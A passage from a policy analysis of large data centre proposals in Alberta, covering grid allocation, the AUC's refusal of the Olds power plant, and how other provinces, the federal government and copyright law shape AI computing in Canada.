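| Data District and Technologies New Energy | C$1.3 billion plan | Unclear | Nothing known | None | No known construction |
| Olds (Synapse) | 1,000 MW | Off-grid gas | Nothing; the AUC refused its power plant | None | Stalled |

### Keephills and CAL-3

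Keephills, west of Edmonton, is the only site besides Meta's with a share of the 1,200 MW that the AESO allocated in Phase 1. In February 2026, TransAlta, which owns the site, signed a memorandum of understanding with the Canadian investment manager Brookfield and CPP Investments, which invests the Canada Pension Plan's money. TransAlta is to provide the land and power, starting with a long-term contract for about 230 MW (TransAlta, 2026).

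The two investors can probably afford the first phase. At Meta's C$13 million per megawatt, 230 MW would cost about C$3 billion, excluding chips. But the investors will probably need a tenant for the computing space, and they have not named one.

The February memorandum covered up to 1,000 MW. By November the proposed maximum was 1,600 MW, according to Calgary Dispatch's *TransAlta’s 1,600-MW data-centre proposal draws scrutiny west of Edmonton* (2026), but the grid allocation was still 230 MW. The other 1,370 MW would have to proceed under the bring-your-own-generation rules. TransAlta's existing plants would help only if the AESO declared them underutilized.

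Parkland County unanimously rezoned more than 3,000 acres of TransAlta's land for data centres in September 2025, TransAlta (2025) reported. The rezoning does not approve any particular project, according to TransAlta's project page. Baxtel's directory entry *TransAlta* lists 2028 as the planned opening and notes that the developers held an open house in October 2026 but still had to apply for a development permit. If they get a permit in early 2027 and take 18 to 36 months to build, the first phase would open between the second half of 2028 and early 2030.

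CAL-3, near Calgary, is a smaller and more conventional project. Its owner, eStruxture, rents space to other companies, so it does not depend on a single hyperscaler. eStruxture committed C$750 million to the 90 MW building in October 2024, according to Invest Alberta's *eStruxture, Canada’s Largest Data Centre Provider, Establishes their First Alberta-based Data Centre* (2024). Green Street News reported that the building would open in 2026.

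That decision came about five weeks before Alberta published its data centre strategy and 20 months before Meta's announcement, so neither can explain it. Invest Alberta says it supported the investment through months of discussions, which may have helped secure it.

### Genesee and Lynx

On 3 December 2026 the US private equity firm Apollo announced a C$14 billion takeover of Capital Power, which owns the Genesee power station southwest of Edmonton. *Capital Power deal means a lot more energy for Alberta data-centre development* (Potkins, 2026) reports that Capital Power's chief executive, Avik Dey, sees room for up to two gigawatts of data centres at Genesee within four years. Dey said the company had been in talks with multiple hyperscalers.

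Genesee has nearly 1,900 MW of gas-fired capacity and about 10,000 acres of land that Capital Power could develop, almost six times the area of Meta's site. But four years looks too optimistic for the full two gigawatts, and a first phase by 2030 is more realistic. The station already supplies Alberta's market, so Capital Power would have to build new plants or persuade the AESO that the station is underutilized. New gas plants could take longer than four years, and Genesee would have to share the province's limited bridging with other projects.

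The other large proposal is next to Meta's. *Another giant data centre is in the works for northern Alberta* (Potkins, 2026) cites Alberta land records showing that a new company linked to Pembina bought 134 acres in Sturgeon County in October 2026. Filings with the AESO describe a data centre there called Lynx, which would use up to 3,600 MW, and a gas plant called Sturgeon Gas that could supply it. Pembina would not discuss its plans for the land, but its chief executive, Scott Burrows, told analysts, "we see this as a business, not a project".

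The 134 acres are less than 8 per cent of the size of Meta's site, so Lynx would need much more land unless its buildings were far more tightly packed. Lynx's customer could also be Meta, whose campus one analyst thinks could eventually reach six gigawatts. That is speculation, but if Meta is the customer, Lynx would make Alberta more dependent on one company instead of bringing in a second.

Together, Keephills, Genesee and Lynx could draw 7,200 MW, or 56 per cent of Alberta's record demand. Only 230 MW of that has a source of power so far. Building enough gas plants to supply the rest would cost about C$34 billion at Greenlight's cost per megawatt.

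### Wonder Valley and the smaller developers

Wonder Valley is the best known of the proposals because its promoter is Kevin O'Leary, an investor and television personality. In December 2024, he announced plans for a 7,500 MW campus in the Municipal District of Greenview, south of Grande Prairie. It would need the output of about eight plants like Greenlight.

Wonder Valley was in a legal dispute over water by September 2026. Walker (2026) reports in *O'Leary Digital appeal adds new front* that Sturgeon Lake Cree Nation is challenging a water licence intended for the campus, and that O'Leary Digital has filed its own appeal. Besides the licence, the developer needs a customer willing to pay for several gigawatts of power, and none is known.

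Beacon AI Centers has no known customer for its six requests in the connection queue either. The Deep Dive's *Swiss-Backed Firm Announces $1.3B Data Center Development in Alberta* puts the plan from Data District and its partner, Technologies New Energy, at about a tenth of Meta's announced investment.

Some approved projects are tiny. In 2025 Havenz Smart Communities had approval for a site in Red Deer County with a 10,800-square-foot data centre and five to seven employees, according to Daily Hive's *Four AI data centre projects are in the works*. Meta's buildings will have more than 260 times as much floor space, but a simple count of proposals gives both projects the same weight.

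### The AUC's two decisions on Olds

Synapse, a company led by Montreal entrepreneur Jason van Gaal, filed the power plant application that the AUC closed in March 2026. In January, Synapse and the town of Olds, north of Calgary, had announced a C$10 billion, one-gigawatt data centre. It would have run off-grid on its own 1,400 MW gas plant. Van Gaal said access to power was a major reason for choosing Olds, according to CoStar News' *Developer details why firm selected Alberta town for country's largest data centre* (2026).

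Synapse applied on 12 February, about two weeks after it began consulting residents in person. The AUC closed the application on 6 March because of problems that included the following, according to the Alberta Utilities Commission's *Application closure* (2026):

- The information package for residents did not appear to mention 600 backup diesel generators.
- The noise study assumed that all 600 would be off at night and that only one would run during daytime tests.
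- The environmental evaluation was an unfinished draft that relied on incomplete winter fieldwork.
- Synapse expected the site to operate for more than 100 years but filed no plan to guarantee money for cleaning it up.
- Synapse had not shown why federal impact assessment law did not apply.

The AUC had not yet judged whether the plant was a good idea, and it left Synapse free to apply again. Synapse did so four weeks later, on 3 April. By then, black and white lawn signs were appearing around Olds, according to *When big data comes to a small town* (Krugel, July 2026). More than 1,500 people and groups asked to take part in the AUC's review.

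The Alberta Utilities Commission refused the second application on 17 August, concluding that the site was "simply not suitable for the proposed development". It found that the plant would be too close to the community and that Synapse had given no compelling reason for the location. More than 700 homes stood within 800 metres of the site.

Energy law scholar Nigel Bankes concludes in *What Can We Learn From A Failed Synapse Or Two?* that neither zoning nor a town's support is enough to justify such a site. Size alone was not the obstacle, since the AUC had approved up to 1,864 MW at Greenlight, in an industrial zone, two months earlier.

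Bankes also criticizes the plan to stay off the grid. Without a grid connection, Synapse needed its own backup. Its second application included 1,800 MW of diesel generators, more than the capacity of the gas plant. Bankes thinks a project like that "should be doomed from the outset". Meta's grid connection gives it a cleaner and quieter backup.

The AUC had told Synapse in March to get a federal ruling or explain better why it did not need one. Synapse argued in its second application that waiting for a ruling would only cause delay, and the AUC went ahead with its review. Bankes found no sign that Synapse had filed with the federal agency, and inferred that Alberta developers may now be able to skip this step. That would save them time but give opponents a reason to distrust the approvals.

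The refusal covers only the power plant, because the AUC did not regulate data centres at the time. Synapse could in theory build the data centre and connect it to the grid, but it would still have to supply new power generation. The planned 600-metre rule under Bill 42 would probably exclude the site.

### Rocky View County's refusal

On 9 September 2025, the council of Rocky View County, next to Calgary, rejected a proposed 1,100-acre data centre campus that might have included its own power plant. The council voted against rezoning the land and against adopting an area structure plan, which sets out how a district will be used and serviced. The project needed both approvals to proceed there, according to the Government of Alberta. The government's summary doesn't include the developer's name or the council's reasons.

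Rocky View County also has eStruxture's CAL-3, so it does not oppose every data centre. In the same month, Parkland County rezoned nearly three times as much land for data centres. The results likely differed partly because Parkland's land surrounds existing power stations, where neighbours are used to heavy industry.

The government presents the Rocky View vote as evidence that the approval process can stop a project. Councils can still block large data centres, but they may lose that power under Bill 42. In November 2026 Calgary was debating whether to pause some rezoning applications for large data centres.

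### Why some projects have advanced

Hyperscalers want to know when they will get power before they commit to a site, while power companies, and usually their lenders, want a long-term customer before building a plant. A developer with neither power nor a customer can remain at the announcement stage for years.

Greenlight and Keephills overcame this problem because they already had grid capacity to offer. CAL-3 is small enough for its owner to finance without one dominant customer. Synapse had a town's support and a large proposed budget, but it had no known customer and chose a site beside hundreds of homes.

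The AESO's draft scoring for Phase 2A is also likely to favour established companies such as Capital Power, TransAlta and Pembina over new developers. The next large project is therefore more likely to be at Genesee, Keephills or Lynx than at Wonder Valley, even though the project announced for Wonder Valley is larger.

### Whether Meta is drawing others

Invest Alberta (2026) said Meta's project would attract more technology investment. Glubish also said Meta would not be the last company to invest and pointed to other gigawatt-scale proposals, according to Benefits and Pensions Monitor's *Big tech picks Alberta for its first Canadian data centre*.

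These are forecasts, and the other proposals only weakly support them, because Keephills, Genesee and Wonder Valley were all in development before Meta's announcement. In 2024, Invest Alberta called eStruxture's investment a signal to the world's largest hyperscalers, but two years later Meta was the only one that had followed with a large campus.

There is better evidence that developers have become more ambitious since July. The AESO was tracking about 8,400 MW more data centre load in November 2026 than in July, and Lynx could account for more than two-fifths of the increase. The targets for Keephills and Genesee have also risen this year. But some developers may simply have been preparing for the AESO's next intake.

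Apollo's C$14 billion takeover of Capital Power is an even less certain sign. Apollo first approached the company in the spring, before Meta confirmed its project, and the two already had a partnership to buy power plants in the United States. Apollo would be buying a company with existing plants, and the deal does not commit anyone to build a data centre. The takeover could still help Genesee if Apollo funds new generation.

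The Government of Alberta also argues that each project makes the next one cheaper to build. This is plausible for Lynx, which could use workers, roads and fibre links that Meta's project brings to the area. But Potkins reports that the cost of building gas plants is rising. A 5 per cent increase in the cost of a plant like Greenlight would add C$230 million, nearly four times what Meta is spending on local public works.

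## How other provinces and the federal government compete for data centres

A hyperscaler that finds Alberta's rules too slow can look elsewhere in Canada, but other provinces have their own limits. Saskatchewan and Ontario both set stricter terms in the second half of 2026, and Quebec and British Columbia ration their hydroelectric power. In June, Manitoba Premier Wab Kinew said a large data centre southeast of Winnipeg would not go ahead because of its size and energy needs, according to the Saskatchewan radio station CKOM.

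### Saskatchewan wants Canadian owners

On 27 August 2026 Saskatchewan announced that new data centres must be Canadian-owned and supply their own electricity. Alberta has a similar policy on electricity but no ownership rule. Jeremy Harrison, the minister in charge of Saskatchewan's Crown corporations, said the real question was where AI infrastructure would be built "and whose laws will govern it", according to BNN Bloomberg's *Saskatchewan says new data centres must be Canadian owned* (2026).

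The written framework is less firm than the announcement. It calls Canadian-owned companies "preferred partners", and the law firm Blakes notes in *Shaping Data Centre Development* that this could be a strict requirement or only a preference. It is also unclear whether the rule covers tenants as well as landlords. If only the landlord has to be Canadian, Meta could rent a building in Saskatchewan and run its own servers there.

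Supplying power could also be harder in Saskatchewan than in Alberta. The radio station CJME reported that the province wants data centres to supply their own power so that they don't strain its grid or use electricity it could export to other provinces. But the provincial utility, SaskPower, has the exclusive right to sell electricity, and Blakes says the province has yet to explain how a developer's own plant would fit with that right. More than 30 applications were waiting when the framework came out.

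The largest project under construction is a 300 MW data centre near Regina that belongs to Bell, Canada's biggest telecom company. It will cost Bell about C$1.7 billion, and its first stage should open in the first half of 2027, according to Cartt.ca's *Bell AI Fabric to build new 300 MW data centre in Saskatchewan*. In late August 2026, crews were framing two of its four buildings.

Bell's site will run on SaskPower's grid and is exempt from the new framework. Harrison said the province had electricity to allocate and wanted to move quickly. Like Meta in Alberta, Bell got grid power before the province told later projects to supply their own.

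Bell's chief executive, Mirko Bibic, has said that the company chose Saskatchewan mainly for its available power and that no public money will be used to build the data centre. But according to the magazine Policy Options, SaskPower, the provincial power utility, is building transmission lines for it, and two other Crown corporations are providing fibre and a gas pipeline. Alberta has no provincial power utility that could do the same for Meta.

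The local approval was rushed by Alberta's standards. The rural municipality of Sherwood received a rezoning application in February 2026, and Bell and the province announced the project in March. Most of the council resigned days later without giving reasons. The province appointed four replacements, and the council approved the data centre in April.

On 14 September, Bell and Saskatchewan signed a non-binding memorandum to expand Bell's AI data centre capacity in the province by as much as 900 MW, for a total of 1,200 MW. Prime Minister Mark Carney and Premier Scott Moe announced the plan together at a national investment summit, according to The Canadian Press' *Bell AI data centre expansion in Sask. announced at investment summit* (2026). Partner companies would build gas plants to power the expansion.

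Bell (2026) says the full project could exceed C$50 billion, including gas plants and tenants' computing equipment, which Meta's announced C$13 billion excludes. Bell will build the expansion only as customers sign up, so for now Saskatchewan has a firm 300 MW project, less than a third the size of Meta's.

Bell's job estimates also deserve some caution. Bell promised at least 80 permanent jobs at the 300 MW site but "up to" 600 at 1,200 MW, nearly twice as many per megawatt. Meta expects about 300 at its 1,000 MW site.

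### Ontario lets a minister choose

Grid companies in Ontario normally have to treat customers without discrimination. Bill 40, which came into force on 11 December 2025, made an exception for data centres. Grid companies can't connect a data centre covered by the law unless it meets requirements the government sets by regulation, according to Mondaq's *The Protect Ontario by Securing Affordable Energy for Generations Act, 2025*.

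The Government of Ontario proposed its criteria on 13 August 2026 in a draft of its *Data Centre Playbook* (2026). One assessment would cover a project's effect on the grid and who pays for upgrades. The other would cover its economic value, contribution to data security and Canadian control, and benefits to the host community. Canadian-owned operators would have an advantage. Ontario would offer help with permits but no cash.

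Ontario published the final version of its criteria on 30 November. Data centres larger than 50 MW must meet them if they applied for a connection on or after 3 June 2025 (Freeman, 2026, *Ontario moving ahead with plan to charge AI data centres more*). New legislation would let the energy minister, Stephen Lecce, approve connections with conditions.

This gives the minister more discretion than Alberta's rules give the AESO. A developer in Alberta can estimate its chances from the AESO's draft scoring of its finances, equipment and power plant. A developer in Ontario also has to guess how much weight the minister will give to jobs or Canadian ownership. Grid studies in Ontario can take more than 12 months, according to BLG's *Data Centre Regulation In Ontario* (2026), compared with the three to six months planned in Alberta.

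Ontario also intends to charge data centres more for power than other customers, including steel and auto plants. The change applies to the Global Adjustment, a charge that covers generation contracts, regulated generation rates and conservation programs. Many large users pay it based on their share of demand in the year's five busiest hours, while smaller customers pay based on how much electricity they use.

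As a simplified example, suppose these costs total C$6 billion a year, and the province draws 20,000 MW in the busiest hours and 15,000 MW on average. A 100 MW data centre running steadily would pay C$30 million under the first method and C$40 million under the second. Under the first method, it could avoid the charge entirely by switching to its own generators for the five busiest hours.

The Ontario Ministry of Energy and Mines' *Economic and Strategic Assessment Framework for New Data Centres* (2026) proposed in August to exclude new data centres above about 1 MW from the first method and put them in a separate rate class, while existing ones kept their current terms. By November the government planned to apply the change to existing data centres too, and to add surcharges for any new power plants and lines. This protects other customers, but it removes a reward for using less power when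 the grid is under most strain, unless the final rate includes a replacement.

Under its AI strategy, Ontario still aims to attract more than five large data centres by 2031, according to The Canadian Press' *Ontario to charge data centres higher electricity rates* (2026). Benefits and Pensions Monitor's *Data centres will foot their own energy bills under Ontario framework* reported that connection requests reached roughly 7,000 MW in August, double the March figure. That is a little over a third of Alberta's July queue. But no project on Meta's scale is known to be under construction in Ontario.

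Local opposition is also a problem in Ontario. Mississauga and Oakville have passed temporary moratoriums, and the province has not offered municipalities a veto. Developers would have to make "substantial investments" in host communities, which may win over some councils.

Ontario will also consider a project's environmental performance, which the Pembina Institute welcomed in *Ontario data centre framework points Canadian policy in a constructive direction*. It cites modelling by the consultancy Dunsky in which power in Ontario costs C$126 per MWh from a mix of renewables and storage and C$148 from gas. Meta's cost for power from Greenlight is probably closer to C$94 per MWh before maintenance. The estimates use different methods, but they suggest why a company might prefer gas in Alberta even if renewables are cheaper than gas in Ontario.

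### Hydro power in Quebec and British Columbia

Quebec and British Columbia offer electricity with very low emissions, but only in limited amounts. Since 2023, projects of 5 MW or more have needed the provincial government's authorisation to get power from Hydro-Québec. In November 2023 the government divided 956 MW among 11 industrial projects, a total slightly smaller than Meta's grid contract alone.

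QScale's campus in Lévis, near Quebec City, is one of Quebec's main AI sites, with a planned capacity of 142 MW. It can serve several customers, but a gigawatt campus would need far more power than Quebec has been giving to any one project.

British Columbia is holding a competition for 400 MW of grid power, with 300 MW for AI and 100 MW for other data centres. Telus, a Canadian telecom company, has proposed a large AI data centre in the province. Even if Telus or another bidder won all 300 MW for AI, it would have less than a third of Meta's grid capacity in Alberta.

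Hydro power has been cheap for customers who can get it. At 2025 industrial rates, a large steady user paid roughly C$55 per MWh in Quebec and C$70 in British Columbia, including transmission. The total in Alberta is about C$77, based on the pool price of C$51 in the third quarter of 2025 and about C$26 for Meta's expected transmission fees. But Quebec and British Columbia could charge data centres more than their ordinary industrial rates, as Ontario intends to do.

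### How the provinces compare

| Province | Leading project | Power source | How access is decided | Price | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alberta | Meta, about 1,000 MW | Grid first, then mainly gas on site | The AESO gives priority to large data centres that add generation | Market price, transmission fees and a levy | Meta under construction; first intake under the new rules late |
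| Saskatchewan | Bell, 300 MW | Provincial grid; gas for the expansion | Provincial intake that favours Canadian owners | New projects pay for their own supply | Bell under construction; intake details to come |
| Ontario | None known on Meta's scale | Grid, mostly nuclear and hydro | The energy minister approves large projects | Higher rate than other users, plus surcharges | Criteria final; legislation announced |
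| Quebec | QScale, 142 MW | Hydro | The government authorises projects of 5 MW or more | About C$55 per MWh at the 2025 industrial rate | Power rationed |
| British Columbia | Telus proposal | Mostly hydro | Competition for 400 MW | About C$70 per MWh at the 2025 industrial rate | Telus project in talks with the federal government |

Alberta's advantage is therefore scale rather than cheap power. A foreign company can get a gigawatt of power there if it pays for enough new generation, without having to convince a minister that its project deserves scarce public power. Saskatchewan has the most similar model, but its preference for Canadian owners could discourage the American companies most able to pay for a large gas plant.

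### Federal money for Canadian-controlled computing

The federal government influences data centres through funding, environmental rules and laws on data and copyright, but it doesn't decide which ones connect to a provincial grid. Its national AI strategy, AI for All, came out on 4 June 2026, five weeks before Meta's announcement. One of the strategy's main concerns is "sovereign compute", meaning computing power that Canada can rely on and control, usually through Canadian operators working under Canadian law.

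Most of the public money comes from an earlier program, the Canadian Sovereign AI Compute Strategy of December 2024. It set aside C$2 billion, including up to C$700 million for commercial data centres, up to C$1 billion for public supercomputers and up to C$300 million to help smaller companies and researchers buy computing time. The program is worth less than a sixth of what Meta plans to spend in Sturgeon County.

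The federal government is also looking for private projects to support. In its 2025 budget, it said it would pick a limited number of large sovereign data centres and negotiate non-binding memoranda with the most promising. In May 2026, Evan Solomon, the federal AI minister, announced progress on Telus's project in British Columbia, which would serve universities as well as industry (Government of Canada, 2026). A non-binding memorandum does not guarantee money or electricity, and Telus will still need power from the province.

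Bell is also pursuing research computing. It signed memoranda with Simon Fraser University in September 2025 and with Queen's University that December (Queen's University, 2025). Bell (2025) described the Simon Fraser plan as a way to strengthen Canada's AI sovereignty. These projects are closer to what the federal government means by sovereign compute than a data centre for one company's apps is.

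In August 2026 the federal government also published principles for responsible data centres. Under these principles, developers should not shift their electricity costs to other Canadians, should report their water use and should respect local approvals. Blakes notes that the principles create no new approvals or requirements, although many companies endorsed them. Critics can cite the principles, but a province can still approve a project that does not meet them.

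### The Canada–Alberta memorandum

Carney and Premier Danielle Smith signed a memorandum on energy on 27 November 2025. Much of the public debate was about oil pipelines, but three of its terms affect data centres:

- **Electricity regulations:** Canada would suspend its Clean Electricity Regulations in Alberta while the two governments negotiated a new agreement on carbon pricing.
- **Carbon pricing:** Alberta's system for large emitters would rise to a minimum effective price of C$130 a tonne. The governments set 1 April 2026 as the deadline for agreeing on the details.
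- **AI computing:** The two governments would support thousands of megawatts of AI computing in Alberta, with a large part of it for sovereign use by Canada and its allies.

The first term matters most for Greenlight. From 2035, the federal regulations would limit a gas plant's yearly emissions to what it would produce if it ran at full output all year and emitted 65 tonnes per gigawatt-hour. Greenlight will emit about 360 tonnes per gigawatt-hour, so it could run at full output for less than a fifth of the year, or somewhat longer with offsets. A company would hesitate to sign a long contract for a plant that might have to sit idle most of the time after its first five years. Smith's claim that the suspension helped Greenlight go ahead is therefore credible.

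The carbon price has the opposite effect, but a small one. If Alberta kept the same benchmark and charged C$130 instead of C$95, Greenlight's yearly bill would rise from roughly C$40 million to C$55 million. That is small compared with the C$650 million a year the plant should earn.

The Deep Dive's *Capital Power Secures 250MW Data Center Deal Following Ottawa-Alberta Energy Agreement* connects the memorandum with Capital Power's preliminary deal in December 2025. The timing suggests a link, but it doesn't show that the memorandum caused the deal. Meta's grid contract and land purchase were under way before the two governments signed.

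### Whether Meta's data centre counts as Canadian capacity

Meta's project will supply about 1,000 of the "thousands" of megawatts the memorandum envisages, but it is much less clear that any of this capacity will be sovereign.

There is a reasonable case for counting the project. The buildings will be in Canada, so Canadian courts and regulators will have more influence over them than over a data centre in Louisiana. Canadians use Meta's apps, and some of their requests may run there. The project could also make later Canadian-controlled projects easier to build.

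But Meta has not promised any of the computing power to Canadian users, and a data centre's location doesn't determine who controls the data in it. The CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law, allows American authorities to require a US company to hand over data it controls, even if the data is stored in another country.

Meta took 970 MW of the 1,200 MW of firm grid capacity that Alberta had to offer. A Canadian-controlled project that wants the same kind of connection must now wait or bring its own generation, so the deal may have made sovereign computing in Alberta harder to build in the short term.

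The critics have the better argument if "sovereign" means computing that Canadians can use and control. Meta's data centre adds to the computing done in Canada and brings economic benefits, but it does little for the federal goal. Meta could change this by leasing part of the site to Canadian researchers or companies on guaranteed terms.

Canadian ownership is not enough, though. If Bell rented its entire Saskatchewan site to American AI companies, Canadians might have little access to the computers. A better test is who has a contractual right to use the chips and which governments can demand the data on them.

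### Whether copyright law keeps AI training out

Shannon Kellogg, vice-president of public policy at Amazon's cloud business, sees copyright law as another obstacle to federal ambitions. Lees and Kennedy report that Kellogg told the September 2026 conference in Calgary that the law essentially bars computing for AI training from Canada and significantly limits the scale of data centres there.

To train a language model, a company copies enormous amounts of text, much of it under copyright. Canada's Copyright Act generally requires the owner's permission to copy a protected work, and it has no express exception for text and data mining, the computer analysis of large collections of material. A company that makes those copies on servers in Alberta risks a lawsuit under Canadian law, so it may prefer to train its models in a country with a clearer exception.

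But the Act doesn't forbid AI training. A company can use material that it owns or has licensed, or whose copyright has expired. It can also argue that its copying is "fair dealing", an exception that covers research and several other purposes. The Supreme Court of Canada has interpreted research broadly enough to include commercial work, but the copying must still be fair. How this applies to training a large AI model is unsettled.

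Writers, publishers and other rights holders say Canada does not need a new copyright exception. In a federal consultation in 2023 and 2024, many of them argued that AI companies should ask permission and pay for licences, while technology companies wanted clearer freedom to mine data. In the rights holders' view, the law prevents unpaid copying but still allows training. Several Canadian news organisations sued OpenAI in Ontario in November 2024, so the legal risk that worries companies like Amazon is real.

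The federal government has not settled the dispute over whether the law allows AI training. It published a report on the consultation in February 2025 but did not change the law, and Lees and Kennedy note that AI for All did not address the issue. But in December 2024 the government committed up to C$240 million to help Cohere, a Toronto company that develops language models, buy computing power from a new data centre in Canada, which suggests it does not think the law prohibits AI training.

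AI companies also face copyright risk in the United States. In June 2025 a US judge found that the AI company Anthropic could legally train its models on books it had bought, but not keep a library of pirated copies. Anthropic later agreed to pay US$1.5 billion to settle the case. American law may still be more favourable to AI companies than Canadian law, but moving servers to the United States doesn't remove the need to obtain training data legally.

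Kellogg's phrase "essentially barred" is therefore too strong a description of the law, though it may accurately describe how cautious some companies are. Amazon would also benefit from a new exception. Meta's decision to build a gigawatt of data centre capacity in Alberta shows that the uncertainty does not prevent very large projects, but Meta has not said how much training it will do there.

If companies keep training models elsewhere, Alberta's data centres would mostly run finished models and store data, as Lees and Kennedy warn. That would make the province's power problem harder, because companies that train models can pause their work, which makes them some of the customers best suited to the interruptible power Alberta is offering.
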